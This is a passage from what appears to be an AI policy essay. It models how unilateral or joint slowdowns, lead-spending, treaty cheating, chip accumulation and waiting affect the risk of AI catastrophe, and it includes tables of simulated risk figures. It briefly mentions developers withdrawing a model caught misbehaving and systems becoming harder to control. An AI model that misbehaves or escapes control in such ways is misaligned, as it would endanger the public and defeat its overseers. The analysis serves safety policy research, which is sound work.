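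The length of the takeoff also affects when it is best to pause. In a 36-month takeoff where productivity triples and half the lessons are lost, Gan finds that the best 12-month pause starts at month 26 and lowers the risk by 6 points more than a pause at the start. Governments would also have time to build verification equipment during a takeoff that long, while in a 9-month takeoff they would have to rely on equipment they had already built.

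## When would slowing down fail to reduce the risk?

Most of the models so far compare a race with a slowdown that everyone joins and keeps to. A real slowdown might include only one company or one country, or collapse after a year. It might also give researchers extra months in which they learn little. Critics of restraint argue that such a slowdown would remove little of the risk that racing adds, or even create more risk.

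### One company slows down alone

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent if one of the three racing companies slows to the pace of the common rule, and to 6 percent if all three do. One company slowing alone therefore achieves about 27 percent of the reduction that all three would achieve together.

Most of that 27 percent comes from the company's own systems. Gan assigns each company a third of the industry's hazard, and by the model's formulas the risk would be 61 percent if the rivals changed nothing. The other four points come from the rivals, which cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. They slow down because they have one fewer serious competitor. The restrained company's chance of winning the commercial prize drops to about 1 percent, and each rival's rises from a third to almost half. A company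 that already expects to win half the time gains proportionally less from another month's head start.

Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction of what a rule would:

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same | Fraction of the full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
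| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals might also speed up when one company slows down. Gan sets the prize at three times the value that each company keeps whoever wins. If the prize were worth less than that value, the formulas imply that the other two companies would race harder when one nearly withdrew. But a smaller prize also slows the race, and when the prize equals that value, the risk with all three racing is already down to 49 percent.

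Gan also finds that a company that slowed down voluntarily would do better by speeding up again. A pledge by one company is therefore weak, both because it leaves most of the danger in place and because the company has an ongoing incentive to break it.

These results assume that each company contributes equally to the hazard. If the danger comes mainly from the strongest system, slowing down reduces the risk much only if the company doing it is clearly ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that a firm can pause and still expect some restraint from its rival, because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper bound on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium of their game. The argument requires a high hazard, because when the hazard is low, their firms can keep racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as they do.

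### A country spends its lead

Some people think a country that is six months ahead could spend six months on safety and still be first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, although it expects a leader that halted to stay ahead for about a year.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how a lead of six months can buy twelve. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11 percent of the gap each month, and at the start it provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, copying fades and the follower slows towards the speed of its own research. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

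catch-up time/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead. When the follower copies nothing, the two are equal.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect less time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt. Their estimate would fit a trailing company that relies on its own research.

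How the leader uses its time matters as much as how much time it has. Gan simulates several policies for the leading country, assuming the follower races at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table gives the probability that either country's systems cause a catastrophe. The main figures assume all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff. The last column assumes the follower continues until it finishes too.

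| What the leader does | Risk | From the leader's systems | From the follower's systems | Risk if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Puts 0.85% into capability research and 5% into safety | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
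| Caps its own monthly hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The 12-month pause uses up the whole lead, so the follower has caught up by the time the leader restarts. A longer slowdown can fail even if the leader stays ahead. If the leader puts 0.85 percent of its computing power into capability research, it takes 47 months to finish, and most of the remaining danger comes from the follower. If the leader cut that share to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months.

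The last two policies leave the total risk higher than racing does. They lower the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent. But they slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up with systems that are equally capable but less safe. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project, which wants most of any slowdown to come late. However, its proposal would have the government loosen the risk limit if China sped up, whereas the leader in Gan's model keeps a fixed limit whatever the follower does.

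The final column shows how much the risk depends on whether the leader's success stops the follower. If it doesn't, a careful leader only postpones the danger. But if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk after a 12-month pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If the follower learned at its slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. Sharing safety findings with the rival could therefore protect the leader too.

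*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, raises the related objection that strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight. That would increase the risk of misalignment only if the new front runner were less careful than the old one. Losing the lead to an equally careful rival might be a serious geopolitical setback, but it would not make the AI systems harder to control.

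American limits would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from American models, and better security would increase this effect. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of copying lengthens the longest safe pause from 12 to about 15 months and lowers the risk after it from 29 to 18 percent. Rendall and colleagues add that racing would not guarantee an American lead either.

### An agreement runs out of time

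If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, neither falls behind. Under the more favourable assumption about the end of the race, Gan finds that a joint 12-month pause lowers the risk from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. But either country could secretly resume capability research.

The temptation to cheat grows during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries had not changed. Inspectors would have less time to detect the cheating, and the leader less time to respond.

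Gan uses a game to work out when this would break an agreement. Each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. With a probability q of catching it, cheating is worth

1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q)

which is no better than 2.5 if q is at least 32 percent. Inspectors can reach that probability over 12 months with fairly light monitoring. Over 5.7 months they need about twice as much, and each country will pay for monitoring only as long as the agreement is still worth more to it than a race.

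| Months since the pause began | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Rate of detection needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 0.70 |

The value drops to 1 just before month 19, and after that neither country would willingly pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until almost month 32. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The agreement would end earlier, at month 11, if either the honest country needed two months to restart its own programme or computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

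Rivals that are closer in strength have less time. A follower six months behind the leader, with equal computing power and no copying, would need only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, so the agreement would fail at the standard monitoring cost but could begin if monitoring cost half as much. Gan also suggests that the two countries commit to equal safety research and verify it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and in the example it extends the agreement to month 25.

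These dates illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how long a real treaty would last, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without any evidence. The game also treats a cheater as successful once it passes the leader's frozen position. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes that position, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first, so cheating would not be worthwhile if finishing first is what matters.

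Under other assumptions, the agreement would hold for less time. The game assumes that an open race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments instead believed the 80 percent figure from Gan's simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart the race would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race survivable, so the agreement would work only from month 6 to month 10. The game also treats each review date separately, but countries that could predict when an agreement would collapse might start cheating well before then.

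Even a 19-month agreement could be worth having, since the joint pauses of 12 and 24 months removed most of the risk. But if the follower continues after the leader finishes, the risk is still 79 percent with a 24-month pause. A temporary agreement would then reduce the risk much less than one that also covered what happens afterwards.

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below the amount used to train some models that were near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

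Under Gan's agreement, countries keep growing their stocks of chips, and a cheater has to hide only what it does with them. Under the coalition's rules, a cheater would also have to hide the chips or deceive on-site inspectors. That should make cheating easier to detect, although Scher and colleagues do not estimate how long detection would take.

Limits on training compute would weaken as algorithms improved, because a run of 10²⁴ operations produces a stronger model each year. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Research is probably harder to monitor than chips, since a small group can develop an algorithm without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that verification could leak sensitive information.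 They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that further progress before adoption could make it less effective.

That gives governments a reason to prepare before they are ready to sign an agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and develop ways to verify compliance.

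### Computing power piles up

Growing stocks of chips could also make the end of a pause dangerous. In Gan's model, where computing power quadruples each year, a takeoff that would last 18 months if it began now would last 11 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause, assuming companies returned to full speed. Researchers would have much less time to study each new system before the next one arrived.

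Whether this cancels the benefit of pausing depends on what researchers learn while they wait. The model's formulas give the following results for a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with 5 percent of computing power in safety research throughout:

| What happens during the pause | Risk |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Chips pile up and researchers learn nothing | 87% |
| Chips pile up and researchers learn at the usual rate | 52% |
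| Chips stop growing and researchers learn at the usual rate | 40% |

Chips that accumulate during a pause cancel about a third of its benefit if research goes well, and make the pause increase risk if researchers learn nothing. The pause leaves risk unchanged if researchers learn a little over a third as fast as usual. Someone who thinks alignment research requires studying the newest models could reasonably doubt that researchers would learn that fast.

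The model may also understate the danger of a sudden jump. Its step hazard ignores speed, so in the model two large advances in one month are no more dangerous than the same advances a year apart. But a company might need time between them to notice that something had gone wrong.

The usual reply is that a rule can limit chips as well as training, as Plan A would. In Gan's model, a halt in chip growth would also keep an agreement from expiring, because a cheating follower would need as long to catch up in the third year as in the first. Without such a halt, governments could limit how fast companies develop AI after the pause, since a company that restarts after a year can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power.

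Even if a pause kept companies from adding chips, they could still advance quickly when it ended. The AI Futures Project notes that they could spend the pause generating training data for later use, and that human engineers would go on making models cheaper to run.

### Waiting is itself dangerous

A slowdown also prolongs state hazard, the danger from systems that already exist. In Gan's model, at racing speed, the benefit of what researchers learn in an extra month outweighs the added exposure by about four to one, but that ratio depends on how productive safety research is.

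In the model, the two effects balance when safety research is about 22 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, a small delay raises the risk. If all the danger were state hazard, instead of half of it, they would balance at about 45 percent. These thresholds do not depend on how dangerous AI is overall, because doubling every hazard doubles both the benefit and the harm of a month's delay. Two people who put the risk of racing at 5 percent and 75 percent should therefore agree on when delay is harmful, if they agree about everything else.

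A faster takeoff narrows the margin by which an extra month's learning outweighs its added exposure. When Gan shortens the takeoff to nine months and keeps the risk at 75 percent, each month is more dangerous. An extra month then adds 0.064 to cumulative hazard through exposure and removes 0.110 through learning, so the reduction is less than twice the increase.

The case against delay is clearest when the state hazard is constant, there is no step hazard and learning proceeds at a fixed rate. Today's systems would then be as dangerous as any later ones, and slower development would only add months of exposure at the end. But faster development reduces the risk in this case only because the model excludes any danger after the takeoff is complete. If the strongest systems remain dangerous afterwards, finishing sooner means spending fewer months with weaker systems and more with stronger ones.

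Developers can also reduce state hazard while they wait, for instance by withdrawing a model they have caught misbehaving. State hazard is mainly an argument against late pauses, and Scher and colleagues' proposal to stop development before AI can automate AI research would avoid most of the problem.

A rule that limits risk instead of speed would in principle let assessors allow a company to go ahead whenever waiting was more dangerous. They would have to estimate both the danger of the existing systems and the value of another month's research, and nobody has measured either. They would also be under pressure from companies that want to be told it is safe to continue.
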